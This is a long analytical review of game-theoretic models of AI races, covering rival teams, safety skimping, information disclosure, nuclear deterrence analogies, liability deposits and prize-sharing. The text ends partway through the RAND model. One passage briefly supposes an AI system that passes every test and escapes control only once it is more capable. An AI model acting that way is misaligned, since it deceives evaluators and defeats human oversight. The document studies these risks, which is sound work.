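More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than skimping on safety. If µ, the importance of capability relative to skimping, is 10 and enmity is at its maximum, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 1.3 to 0.5 per cent. The chance falls because only weak teams take risks in that setting, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

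Knowing a rival's capability can either raise or lower the risk of disaster. Suppose two fully hostile teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2. If each knows only its own capability, the stronger team sets its safety level at 0.75 and wins with a 25 per cent risk of disaster. If both capabilities are public, the stronger team sees that its lead is only 0.3 and cuts its safety level to 0.3, which raises the risk to 70 per cent. But if the capabilities are 1.2 and 0.2, making them public cuts the risk from 40 per cent to zero, because the stronger team can see that its lead is large enough to take full precautions and still win.

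When enmity is at its maximum, the harm from close races outweighs the benefit from lopsided ones on average. This can change when enmity is lower and skill matters little. With two teams, and both enmity (e) and the importance of skill (µ) set at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 67 per cent if each also knows the other's. Complete ignorance is still safest, at 50 per cent, but it is more useful as a benchmark than as a policy, because a company that has been building AI for years can hardly be ignorant of its own ability.

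### Polborn's model: the least careful player sets the risk

Armstrong and colleagues assume that only one team finishes. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) instead allows all the rivals to finish, and any of them can destroy everyone.

Each of N players decides how loosely to restrict its technology. Past some threshold the technology causes a catastrophe, but nobody knows in advance where the threshold is. To show how badly experts can misjudge such things, Polborn cites an early American hydrogen bomb that exploded with two and a half times the calculated force because its designers had thought that one ingredient, lithium-7, was nearly inert. The threshold is the same for everyone, so if the player with the loosest restrictions doesn't cross it, nobody does, and the risk depends only on that player.

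If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize, and looser restrictions make a system stronger. A player with looseness x wins with probability x^α divided by the sum of x^α for all the players. The exponent α measures how decisive an advantage is. Against a single rival, a player whose x is 10 per cent higher has odds of winning of about 1.3 to 1 if α is 3, and about 17 to 1 if α is 30. Winning is worth π, surviving without winning is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −1. If π = 0.1, a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good, relative to surviving without winning.

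A player with tighter restrictions than the loosest player can relax them to that player's level and improve its chance of winning without adding any risk, so in equilibrium everyone matches the loosest player. The level they settle on depends on the player with the highest π, who gains most from loosening restrictions further. The others may think the risk is absurd, but being more careful would reduce their chance of winning without making anyone safer. Polborn compares the players to criminal gangs that each gain by being more violent than the others, although all of them suffer if the violence provokes a government crackdown.

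For the players to stop at a given level, this condition must hold:

(N − 1)/N² × π/(1 + π/N) × α ≤ ε.

The left-hand side measures how strongly competition pulls the most reckless player towards looser restrictions. On the right, ε is the percentage fall in everyone's chance of survival when that player loosens its restrictions by 1 per cent. For example, ε is 2 if the chance falls from 60 to 58.8 per cent.

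With π = 0.1 and two players, the left-hand side is 1/4 × 0.1/1.05 × α, or about 0.024α. With ten players, it is 9/100 × 0.1/1.01 × α, or about 0.009α. Polborn also works through a case in which the risk rises in proportion to looseness. In that case, the risk of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is 6.7 per cent with two players and 2.6 per cent with ten if α is 3, and 42 per cent and 21 per cent if α is 30.

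If α is high enough, the players drop every restriction, however small the prize. Suppose a system without restrictions has a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Two players with π = 0.1 will abandon all their restrictions once α passes 42, the point at which a system 10 per cent stronger than its rival has odds of about 55 to 1 of winning. Each player then faces a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 25 per cent chance of winning a prize a tenth as large as the loss from the catastrophe. Both would have been much better off with full restrictions, but either player could then have made itself almost certain to win by loosening its own slightly.

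This result depends on the assumption that loosening restrictions costs nothing. Polborn acknowledges that it can fail if getting ahead is itself expensive, as when a company has to build larger data centres. But his condition describes only the safest equilibrium. Dropping every restriction is always an equilibrium too, even if α is low, because no player can reduce the risk alone once a rival has dropped theirs. Polborn suggests that players could avoid that outcome if they moved one after another.

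### Whether more rivals make the race more dangerous

Polborn concludes that two rivals are the worst case and that adding more makes everyone more careful. With more rivals, a slight advantage is less likely to decide the winner, but a player who dies in a catastrophe loses just as much no matter how many others die.

But he proves this only for π up to 1. The table shows the left-hand side of his condition for larger prizes.

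| Value of π | Two rivals | Three rivals | Ten rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.024α | 0.022α | 0.009α |
| 2 | 0.25α | 0.27α | 0.15α |
| 10 | 0.42α | 0.51α | 0.45α |
| 100 | 0.49α | 0.65α | 0.82α |

Three rivals are more dangerous than two once π exceeds 1, and even ten are more dangerous than two once π reaches 10. When the prize is this large, a player in a catastrophe mainly loses its chance of winning, and that chance is smaller when there are more competitors.

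Polborn thinks values of π above 1 are unlikely, because such a player would rather toss a coin between the prize and the catastrophe than survive without the prize. He says almost nobody would make that bet if the alternative were the status quo, but a loser in this model doesn't get the status quo. A government might value winning at 100, the present world at 60, a rival's victory at 20 and extinction at 0. It would refuse to toss the coin if it could keep the present world. But compared with losing, winning is 80 points better and extinction is 20 points worse, so π is 4.

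His comparison also holds the most reckless player's π fixed as others join, but a newcomer may be more reckless than anyone already in the race. If a third player with π = 0.5 joins two players with π = 0.1, the left-hand side rises from 0.024α to 0.095α. If α is 3 and risk is proportional to looseness, the chance of catastrophe rises from 6.7 to 22 per cent, because the original players match the newcomer's looseness.

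Polborn's model and the older one by Armstrong and colleagues disagree mainly for reasons other than how they value the outcomes. Polborn's π is equivalent to e/(1 − e) in the older model, so π = 0.1 corresponds to an enmity of 1/11. At that enmity, with µ at 0.5 and no knowledge of capabilities, two teams in the older model take full precautions, while ten run a 45 per cent risk of disaster. Risk therefore still rises with the number of teams, which is the opposite of Polborn's result.

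The main reason is that the models differ in whose carelessness can cause harm. In the older model, a team's own carelessness can hurt it only if it wins. With ten teams, that happens one time in ten, so a team risks less by skimping on safety as the number of teams grows, while the gain from skimping stays the same if no team knows its own or any other team's capabilities. In Polborn's model, a player that goes beyond the others endangers itself whether or not it would have won. As the number of players grows, that danger stays high and the gain shrinks.

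Which model fits AI better depends on whether the first powerful system would shut out the rest. Several companies now sell systems of similar strength, which is closer to Polborn's model. But he assumes a common threshold, so ten equally careless companies are no more dangerous than one. If their systems could fail independently, each company would add to the danger. In his example with α at 3, ten players each running an independent 2.6 per cent risk would have a combined risk of 23 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for two players at 6.7 per cent each. This calculation keeps the players' choices unchanged, but they might choose differently if they faced separate risks.

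In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) finds that the danger rises with the number of companies. He models the period between AI that automates programming and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. He uses a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe for three companies at full speed, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The same assumptions give 53 per cent for two companies and 81 per cent for four. Each company keeps all the benefit of its own speed but creates only a fraction of the total danger, and that fraction shrinks as others join.

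In Gan's example, if each new company instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the pressure on each company to hurry peaks at three companies and then eases. The total risk still rises with every company added, up to five, the most he tries. Gan stresses that these numbers are illustrations, not estimates. Even so, Polborn's result looks like a special case, because it requires modest prizes, a shared threshold and newcomers no more reckless than the existing players.

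### Whether rivals should know each other's progress

The finding that knowledge is dangerous also depends on the model's assumptions. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins, but real research involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model for two states. A race is decisive if a small lead almost guarantees victory. In the paper's formula, a lead of 0.5 gives a state a 62 per cent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, and more than 99 per cent when it is 10.

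A more decisive race is usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to win the race. Decisiveness also determines whether openness makes the race safer. When Emery-Xu and colleagues set enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge if decisiveness is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. When decisiveness is low, luck plays a larger part, so two states that learn they are level have less reason to drop their precautions, while openness still discourages a state that is far behind.

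Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles rapidly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. They think reliable information might have prevented this race. In the space race, information had the opposite effect. Sputnik's launch showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the United States hurried to catch up. One American satellite launch failed in December 1957, and another reached orbit the following month.

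Both stories show governments responding to what they believed about a rival, but they are weaker evidence about safety, since the missile case is mainly about how many weapons each side built. The atomic bomb is a third example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the path to a bomb was clearer, and the American project had become secretive and fast. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the change to growing decisiveness, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which would have raised enmity too, so the two effects are hard to separate.

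They also consider races in which the losing state's work is dangerous too. If neither state knows its own capability and enmity is 0.9, dividing the danger equally between winner and loser cuts each state's precautions by up to 45 per cent, compared with a race in which only the winner's work is dangerous. A state that hostile hardly cares whether disaster follows its rival's victory, and if it wins, its own precautions reduce only its half of the danger. Recklessness can also spread, as in Polborn's model. A democracy racing an autocracy that fears disaster less takes fewer precautions than it would if it were racing another democracy.

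A laggard may hold back even without full information about the leader. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of risky technology races between states, a laggard that is moderately hostile or not very capable uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, the players choose their precautions once, so they can't use what they learn to reward a careful rival or respond to a careless one. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can adjust their speed at any moment, and openness helps them hold back. If a company can hide its latest system until release, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so it has more to gain by breaking an understanding to go slowly. The longer the delay before release, the harder such an understanding is to sustain.

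Sharing discoveries reduces the risk of catastrophe more than revealing how strong a company is. In Gan's model, if every company publishes its findings immediately, each company's research advances all of them equally, so none can get ahead. They then slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 6 per cent. Gan warns that in practice companies publish late and leave things out, and that what they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

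Transparency can make a race safer or more dangerous. If a small lead is enough to win, a company that learns a rival is just behind may cut corners for fear of being overtaken. But if the company can see that its rival has slowed down, it has a reason to slow down too.

### The objection that unsafe systems are useless

The models of Armstrong, Polborn and Emery-Xu assume that precautions make a competitor weaker. A critic can reply that precautions often make a competitor stronger. Customers do not want an AI system that deletes their files, and a general does not want a weapon that ignores orders. If making a system safer also makes it more useful, competition should reward safety.

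*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that competition can push developers into risks they would prefer to avoid, but denies that it always does. It lists legal liability and the benefits of reliable systems among the factors that can change the result. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work by Stafford and others in which investments in safety and in progress reinforce each other.

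The models already include part of this objection, that a system that causes a disaster is worth nothing to its owner. Armstrong and colleagues give the winner a payoff of 0 in that case. The objection adds to the models only if precautions improve a system before any disaster, making a careful developer more likely to win.

Suppose some precautions help a team compete and others hold it back. In the example with five fully hostile teams that know nothing about their capabilities, the equilibrium safety level was 0.4, for a 60 per cent risk. Now suppose precautions raise a team's score until its safety level reaches 0.6 and lower the score after that. No team will go below 0.6, since doing so would make its AI both more dangerous and less competitive, so the risk falls to 40 per cent. But no team will go above 0.6 either, because further precautions would still reduce its chance of winning.

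How much this helps depends on which dangers show up in ordinary use. Customers will soon notice if a system gives wrong answers or breaks things, and the developer will lose business. A system that behaves well in every test and escapes control only when it becomes more capable can sell well until then. Some precautions also reduce usefulness directly. Polborn interprets looseness in AI as how much a system may do on its own. A system that has to ask permission before every step is safer but slower.

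Even safety research that doesn't slow companies down may lower the risk by less than it otherwise would, because rivals can respond by going faster. Gan tries making safety research 25 per cent more productive. If the three companies kept to their old pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But because the danger is lower, each company puts more of its computing power into making its AI more capable, and the chance falls only to 66 per cent.

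## Why a catastrophe that would strike everyone may not deter a racer

In Polborn's model, rivals take more care when the catastrophe would be worse relative to the prize. But Tan concludes that once rivals are racing to AGI, the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on when they deploy. Many people credit the fear of nuclear war with keeping the superpowers from attacking each other during the Cold War. Tan argues that AGI is different because a country could avoid nuclear retaliation by not attacking, but it cannot avoid an AGI catastrophe by letting a rival go first.

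### Why nuclear retaliation deters

A country that launches a nuclear attack can expect retaliation, which it can avoid by waiting. The worse the retaliation would be, the stronger the reason to wait.

But waiting is safe only if the rival waits too. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, worked out how much this matters. He was an economist at RAND, and he compared four outcomes for each government: peace, striking first, being struck first, and both sides striking. If a government thinks its rival will strike with probability q, it should wait as long as

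(1 − q)(peace − striking first) > q(both striking − being struck first).

The left-hand side is what the government saves by waiting if the rival was never going to attack, and the right-hand side is what it loses by waiting if the rival was going to attack. The two sides are equal at a value of q that Ellsberg called the "critical risk". The table gives this value for invented payoffs, first for a rival whose weapons a surprise attack could destroy, then for one whose weapons would survive.

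| | Rival's weapons vulnerable | Rival's weapons secure |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | 100 | 100 |
| Striking first | 80 | 10 |
| Both striking | 40 | 5 |
| Being struck first | 0 | 0 |
| **Critical risk** | **33%** | **95%** |

A government facing vulnerable weapons does better to strike if it thinks the chance of an attack is above one in three. If the weapons are secure, it should wait unless it is almost sure an attack is coming.

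Deterrence therefore requires a secure second strike, which an article in Air & Space Forces Magazine defines as the ability to hit back even after a well-coordinated surprise attack. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, warned that the United States might not have one. He thought a surprise attack could leave so few American bombers that their retaliation would hurt the Soviet Union less than its past wars had. According to The Defense Post (2024), new missiles soon made this worry outdated. From 1960 the United States deployed Minuteman missiles in underground silos and Polaris missiles on submarines.

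Adding weapons can weaken deterrence. Ellsberg considered a plan to place unprotected, slow-firing American missiles in Europe. Soviet missiles could easily destroy these weapons, so the plan would add little to the retaliation that Soviet leaders had to fear. But it would make an American first strike more damaging. Soviet leaders would have more to lose by waiting, and a weaker suspicion of an American attack would be enough to make them strike.

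### Where nuclear deterrence can fail

Even with secure weapons, deterrence depends on reliable warning and commanders who act rationally. Ellsberg listed false alarms, hasty decisions, erratic leaders and subordinates acting without orders among the ways a war could start even if neither government had reason to want one.

Several incidents came close to causing nuclear war. On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet attack because data from an exercise had entered the live warning system. Officers checked the satellites and radars and found no sign of an attack. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American ships dropped practice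 depth charges near a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, its captain wanted to fire the torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

Defenders of deterrence can point out that people held back each time. Secure weapons also helped in the two false alarms, since a country that can retaliate after an attack can wait to check whether the attack is real. But a policy that relied on Petrov's judgement had a small margin of safety. Rendall and colleagues think AI could shrink it, because leaders in a crisis might have to interpret huge amounts of AI-generated data quickly.

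Fear can also reinforce itself. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined how this might lead two rational governments into war. Each fears an attack, then fears that the other will attack out of fear, and so on, until a small initial suspicion becomes a large one. In Ellsberg's terms, q rises on both sides although neither has become more hostile.

Later models confirm that expectations matter as much as the damage. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2010), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, find that weapons deter reliably when both sides have complete information, but larger stocks can either strengthen or weaken peace when each is unsure about the other. *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020) reports that making war more costly does not always make it less likely. In *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, two states in a crisis may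 fight a conventional war that could turn nuclear, even though neither would start a nuclear war to win what is at stake.

Nobody can rerun the Cold War to see how much of the peace was due to luck. But if the conditions for deterrence hold, the worse a nuclear war would be, the stronger each government's reason not to start one.

### Tan's cancellation effect

Tan published his model in December 2025 and revised it in May 2026. Two rivals can each deploy AGI, and the game ends when one of them does. V is the value of a safe AGI, I is the cost of deploying it, and S is the share of the value that goes to the rival who comes second. π is the probability that the system is safe (in Polborn's model it was the prize), so the risk p is 1 − π. D is the loss each rival suffers in a catastrophe.

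The first to deploy can expect

L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the second can expect

F = SπV − (1 − π)D.

The second rival pays no deployment cost, but it suffers the catastrophe all the same, so the term (1 − π)D stands in both payoffs. Each rival prefers going first to coming second if L is greater than F. When we compare the two, the catastrophe drops out, and the condition becomes

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π).

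Tan calls this the "cancellation effect". Rivals deploy once V passes this threshold, whatever the size of D.

Whether going first is worth anything in itself is a separate matter. L is above zero only if

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π),

and this threshold rises with D. Tan also works out when a planner who cared about both rivals would deploy. The planner adds the two payoffs together and so counts D twice. If S is zero, the planner's threshold is (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π.

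The table gives the thresholds for a race in which the second rival gets nothing (S = 0), deployment costs 1, and the system has an even chance of being safe (π = 0.5).

| | D = 10 | D = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals deploy once V passes | 2 | 2 |
| Deployment pays for the first rival once V passes | 12 | 102 |
| Deployment pays for both rivals together once V passes | 22 | 202 |

Suppose V is 8. If D is 10, going first is worth 4 − 5 − 1 = −2 and coming second is worth −5. If D is 100, going first is worth −47 and coming second −50. Going first is better by 3 in both cases, even though it has an expected loss.

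Tan calls the range between the first two thresholds the "suicide region". In this example it runs from 2 to 12 if D is 10, and from 2 to 102 if D is 100. A worse catastrophe makes the region wider, but it does not make anyone deploy sooner, because the lower threshold stays at 2. What changes is that rivals now deploy at an expected loss in cases where deployment would otherwise have paid. (One of Tan's propositions subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order, though his explanation of it is correct.)

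In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Tan drew the political conclusion that mutual destruction no longer deters and is "merely a baseline condition". He cites the acceleration of AI development in the United States and China in 2024 and 2025, while experts were warning of existential risk. This is weak evidence for the cancellation effect, because governments that did not believe the warnings would have done the same.

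### The actor who thinks it is safer than its rival

The cancellation is exact only if both rivals' systems are equally risky. Many developers believe that theirs would be safer. If S is zero, the advantage of going first is then

L − F = π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival).

The last term, which Tan calls the "saviour premium", is the value of preventing a less careful rival from deploying. It grows with the danger, unlike the shared loss.

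Suppose an actor thinks its own system has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 45 per cent. If D is 10, the premium is 0.5 and the actor will deploy once V passes 1 instead of 2. If D is 100, the premium is 5, which is more than the cost of deployment. The actor should then deploy first to keep the rival from doing so, even if AGI has no economic value. Greater fear of a catastrophe can therefore give an actor a stronger motive to hurry.

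Tan finds this reasoning among the heads of AI companies. In his summary of their statements, Dario Amodei argues that Anthropic has to be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, Elon Musk says he founded xAI to correct competitors' systems that he saw as misaligned, and Sam Altman of OpenAI presents American AGI as a hedge against authoritarian versions. A founder who mainly wanted money or fame would also have reason to say these things.

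The motive can make sense when somebody is certain to deploy and one developer really is more careful, because everyone is then better off if that developer goes first. But if two rivals each believe they are the safer one, at least one is wrong, and both hurry. Hurrying leaves less time for the safety work that was supposed to justify going first.

The formula can also favour holding back. If D is 100, an actor who puts its own chance of being safe at 45 per cent and its rival's at 50 per cent should let the rival go first unless V is above about 13. A larger catastrophe would give this actor more reason to hold back. But developers seldom think their competitors are more careful than themselves.

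### What changes if both rivals can wait

F is what an actor gets if its rival has deployed, not if nobody deploys. Tan's comparison leaves out this third outcome.

He does include it when he discusses nuclear weapons. There he sets the value of waiting at zero, because the status quo continues, and finds that a first strike pays only if

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π,

where π is now the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be fired. This is the same formula as the one for when deploying AGI pays, with S at zero. The two cases come apart only because Tan compares a nuclear strike with peace but compares deploying AGI with a rival's deployment. If AGI rivals could also preserve the status quo by waiting, and trusted each other to do so, they would deploy from 12 or 102 instead of from 2, and a larger catastrophe would deter them.

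How much trust they need can be worked out in Ellsberg's way. Take V = 8 again, and suppose that an actor who waits expects its rival to deploy with probability q, while an actor who deploys is sure to be first. If neither deploys, both get zero. With D at 10, waiting is worth −5q and deploying is worth −2, so the actor should wait if q is below 40 per cent. With D at 100, waiting is worth −50q and deploying −47, so it should wait unless q is above 94 per cent. (If both may try at once and a coin toss decides who is first, these figures rise to 57 and 97 per cent.) In general, the critical risk is

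q = 1 − (πV − I) / ((1 − π)D),

which approaches 1 as D grows. D drops out of the decision completely only if each rival is certain that the other will deploy.

Tan defends his model by saying that it describes a race already under way, in which rivals accelerate by default. He contrasts it with the model of Abraham and colleagues, whose players can still choose whether to race. Tan's description fits research, where the leading companies are plainly hurrying. But deploying a system with an even chance of killing everyone is a separate decision, and the rival faces the same payoffs in making it. A rival who expects you to wait has no reason to deploy at a loss. Each side races because it expects the other to, as in Schelling's account of surprise attack.

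That may not be much comfort, because mistrust does the most harm when the prize is almost worth the danger. When V is 11 and D is 10, deploying lowers an actor's expected payoff by only 0.5, and a 10 per cent suspicion of its rival is enough to justify deploying.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study the same problem between two firms that can stop at any time. The more advanced the leading technology, the greater the chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point at which it would stop if its rival stood still, and that point comes earlier when the risk is higher. If firms learn too slowly that their rival has stopped, both may race until the disaster comes. When the risk is high enough that each would stop if the other did, firms that strongly suspect their rival will never stop always race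 to disaster, while firms with high trust almost always stop.

The assumption of equal risk has a second weakness. Tan himself assumes that the chance of a safe system, π, rises with the time τ spent on safety research, according to π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the speed of learning. Suppose that π has reached 0.5 and λ is 0.1 a year. If an actor waits and its rival deploys a year later, the risk will have fallen from 50 to about 45 per cent. With V = 8 and D = 100, deploying now is worth −47, but losing to the rival in a year's time is worth about −45. The actor should wait even though it is certain to lose. If D is only 10, it should still deploy. So the catastrophe cancels out only when the rival is ready to deploy almost immediately.

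Restraint can also change the risk because it keeps a careful actor in the race. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a country that pauses for safety may still win, and there is no catastrophe if it does. They find that a country that regards the loss of control as bad enough should pause even while its rival races.

These objections apply to Tan's prediction that a warning shot, a smaller AI disaster that people survive, will not end the race. He argues that it would raise the rivals' estimates of D, but that D has no effect on deployment. It may even speed up the race if each rival concludes that the other is too careless to be allowed to win. But in the example with V at 8, a disaster that raised both rivals' estimates of D from 10 to 100 would raise the critical risk from 40 to 94 per cent. Two rivals who each put the chance of the other deploying at 60 per cent would deploy before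 the disaster and wait after it.

### Making the first to deploy liable

Tan wants to change the payoffs, since he thinks that voluntary pauses leave the incentive to race intact. His first remedy is a private liability, K, which falls only on the actor who deploys. The payoff for going first becomes

L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)(D + K) − I.

K does not appear in the second rival's payoff, so it does not cancel. The rivals now deploy once

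V > (I + (1 − π)K) / ((1 − 2S)π).

If S is zero, setting the liability K at 2D raises this threshold to the planner's. In the example where D is 10, a liability of 20 raises it from 2 to 22.

Tan concedes that a fine for causing the end of the world is useless because "there will be no one alive to pay out". He therefore proposes that developers hand over the money before deployment, either to an independent custodian or through a catastrophe bond, which keeps it in a separate legal entity. A developer who deployed without an independent safety certificate would lose the deposit even if nothing went wrong.

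Taking the deposit after any uncertified deployment is a better design than the one in his formula, which charges K only if the system fails. A deposit of 2(1 − π)D is then enough, which is 10 in the example instead of 20. But a developer killed by its own system has no use for the money. If it therefore counts the loss of the deposit only in the cases where it survives, the required deposit is 20 again.

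Either way, the deposit would be impossibly large for a catastrophe that kills everyone. At $10 million a life, the lives of all Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, and twice that is roughly 60 times the world's yearly output. Tan accepts that no company or state could post such a deposit and thinks liability is most useful against disasters that people would survive. He adds that smaller deposits would still reduce the risk of extinction, because the same faults in a system could cause either kind of disaster and a developer cannot tell in advance which it will be. His argument is plausible if the inspection for the certificate covers those faults. If inspectors can detect only the milder ones, a developer could pass the inspection, keep its deposit and still cause a catastrophe.

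States pose a harder problem than companies, because no authority can require a deposit from both the United States and China. Tan admits that even if both paid, a country that expected AGI to give it complete dominance might consider the deposit a reasonable price. It might also expect to be powerful enough to take the money back.

Current practice is far from Tan's proposal. In September 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan notes that the accord provides for safety controls and audits but no penalties, so a company that deploys early loses nothing under it.

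Between states, the threat of sabotage could serve the same purpose as liability. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh mention proposals for the United States and China to sustain cooperation by threatening to sabotage or destroy each other's projects. Like nuclear retaliation, this would punish only the side that went ahead. But a threat of force has to be believable, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a country going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They also doubt that an attack could reliably eliminate a rival's AI programme.

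### Sharing the prize

Tan's second remedy is to give the rival who comes second a larger share of the value, S. This makes losing less frightening and so reduces the hurry to be first. The share needed to bring the rivals' threshold up to the planner's is

S* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D).

When π is 0.5 and I is 1, the required share is 45.5 per cent if D is 10 and 49.5 per cent if D is 100. The required share stays below half however bad the catastrophe is. The table shows why Tan needs a share so close to half.

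| Second rival's share | Rivals deploy once V passes |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 40% | 10 |
| 45% | 20 |
| 50% | Never |

Giving away a quarter of the prize hardly changes anything. Giving away half means nobody gains by going first, because the second rival receives just as much without paying for deployment.

Tan suggests a windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. Under such a clause, AI companies would commit to sharing extreme profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* examines the idea in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. In that model, a guaranteed share would work like lower enmity between teams, because a team that shares in a rival's success loses less when the rival wins.

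The problem with this scheme arises after a success, since a catastrophe leaves no prize to share. Tan assumes that the winner will dominate its rival militarily and economically, yet relies on the winner to hand over nearly half of what it has won. A company might do so if a court can still enforce its promise. But a state with the power Tan describes could refuse, and a rival that foresees this will race as before. The promise is easier to believe if AGI gives a smaller lead, but then there is less need for it. Some of the prize may also be impossible to share, because two countries can divide the income from AGI but cannot both be the dominant power.

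Tan also wants prize-sharing to accompany verification. If inspectors report that the leader is about to deploy, the laggard may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing. A guaranteed share of the prize would give the laggard less reason to rush.

Gan's simulation supports the emphasis on the prize. With three companies racing, a common limit on research would cut the risk from 75 per cent to about 4 per cent. Removing the contest for the prize, while each company still counted only its own part of the danger, would achieve more than 90 per cent of that reduction. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent, it would achieve 69 per cent. The contest looks less important if Gan first makes each company count the whole danger and then removes the contest. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the reduction in the 75 per cent case and 44 per cent in the 25 per cent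 case. But Gan did not measure how strongly companies respond to the prize. He assumed that they use half their computing power for research and chose the strength of the contest to fit, so the simulation shows how much sharing the prize could achieve if the contest drives them.

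## When each rival would prefer that both stop

Deposits and prize-sharing change what a rival gains by going first. If the danger is high enough, rivals may need neither, because each would already rather halt than race if it were sure the other had halted.

### The same game at two levels of risk

Suppose two countries could each build a superintelligence. Each values a safe win at 1, a safe win by the other country at −1, a catastrophe at −9, and a world in which nobody builds one at 0. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. These assumptions come from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong whose author teaches philosophy. The table shows what a country can expect.

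| | Risk of 5% | Risk of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| You race, rival halts | 0.5 | −1 |
| Both halt | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| You halt, rival races | −1.4 | −2.6 |

At a risk of 5 per cent, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. A country that races gets 0.5 instead of 0 if its rival halts, and −0.45 instead of −1.4 if its rival races. Both countries therefore race, though both would be better off if neither did. At 20 per cent, the game becomes a stag hunt. Racing is still the better reply to a rival that races, but if the rival halts, a country gets −1 by racing and 0 by halting.

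The size of the catastrophe matters only if the rival halts. A country then faces the same choice as a lone actor and should halt if p is above G/(G + D), which is 10 per cent here.

Suppose a country's rival races, and let L be the country's loss from coming second to a safe winner. The expected value of racing is (1 − p)(G − L)/2 − pD, and the expected value of halting is −(1 − p)L − pD. The term pD cancels, as in Tan's model, so racing is better by (1 − p)(G + L)/2.

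The essay responds to people who think a treaty is hopeless, including Hunter Ash. Ash argued that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but that building AGI is the same act as using it, so a country that holds back has nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that deterrence fails unless the risk p is "well north of 50%". The essay replies that the threshold is 50 per cent only if D = G. If D = 99G, it is 1 per cent. Ash is right that a country gains nothing by halting once its rival is committed to racing. But a rival that believes the risk is above the threshold has no reason to race against a country that has halted.

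The author also points out that L does not appear in the threshold, so the fear of losing cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But L does affect how much a country needs to trust its rival before it should halt. With a risk of 20 per cent and L = 1, a country should halt if it puts the chance of its rival racing below 56 per cent. With L = 5, that limit falls to 29 per cent. As with Tan's payoffs, mistrust does more harm when the risk is only just above the threshold. With a risk of 12 per cent and L = 1, the limit is 19 per cent.

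In the comments under the essay, the author considers what happens if the loser's system could also cause a catastrophe. If two racing countries each run an independent 20 per cent risk, the combined risk is 36 per cent. Racing against a rival that also races is then worth −3.24, while halting alone is still worth −2.6. With these payoffs, once the risk from each system is above about 11 per cent, each country should halt whatever the other does.

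### The RAND model

Abraham and colleagues at RAND model two countries that each choose between a careful "baseline" route to AGI and an accelerated one. Exactly one country develops AGI whichever routes they choose, so restraint here means developing it carefully, not giving it up. The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same route, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. Both countries lose c if either accelerates.

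A country whose rival stays careful can raise its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x by accelerating. It gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c and a stag hunt if it is smaller. If A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 80 = 16.

| | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| You accelerate, rival stays careful | 66 | 51 |
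| Both stay careful | 60 | 60 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 35 |
| You stay careful, rival accelerates | 34 | 19 |

If the rival accelerates, staying careful lowers your payoff by 16 in both columns, because you pay c either way.

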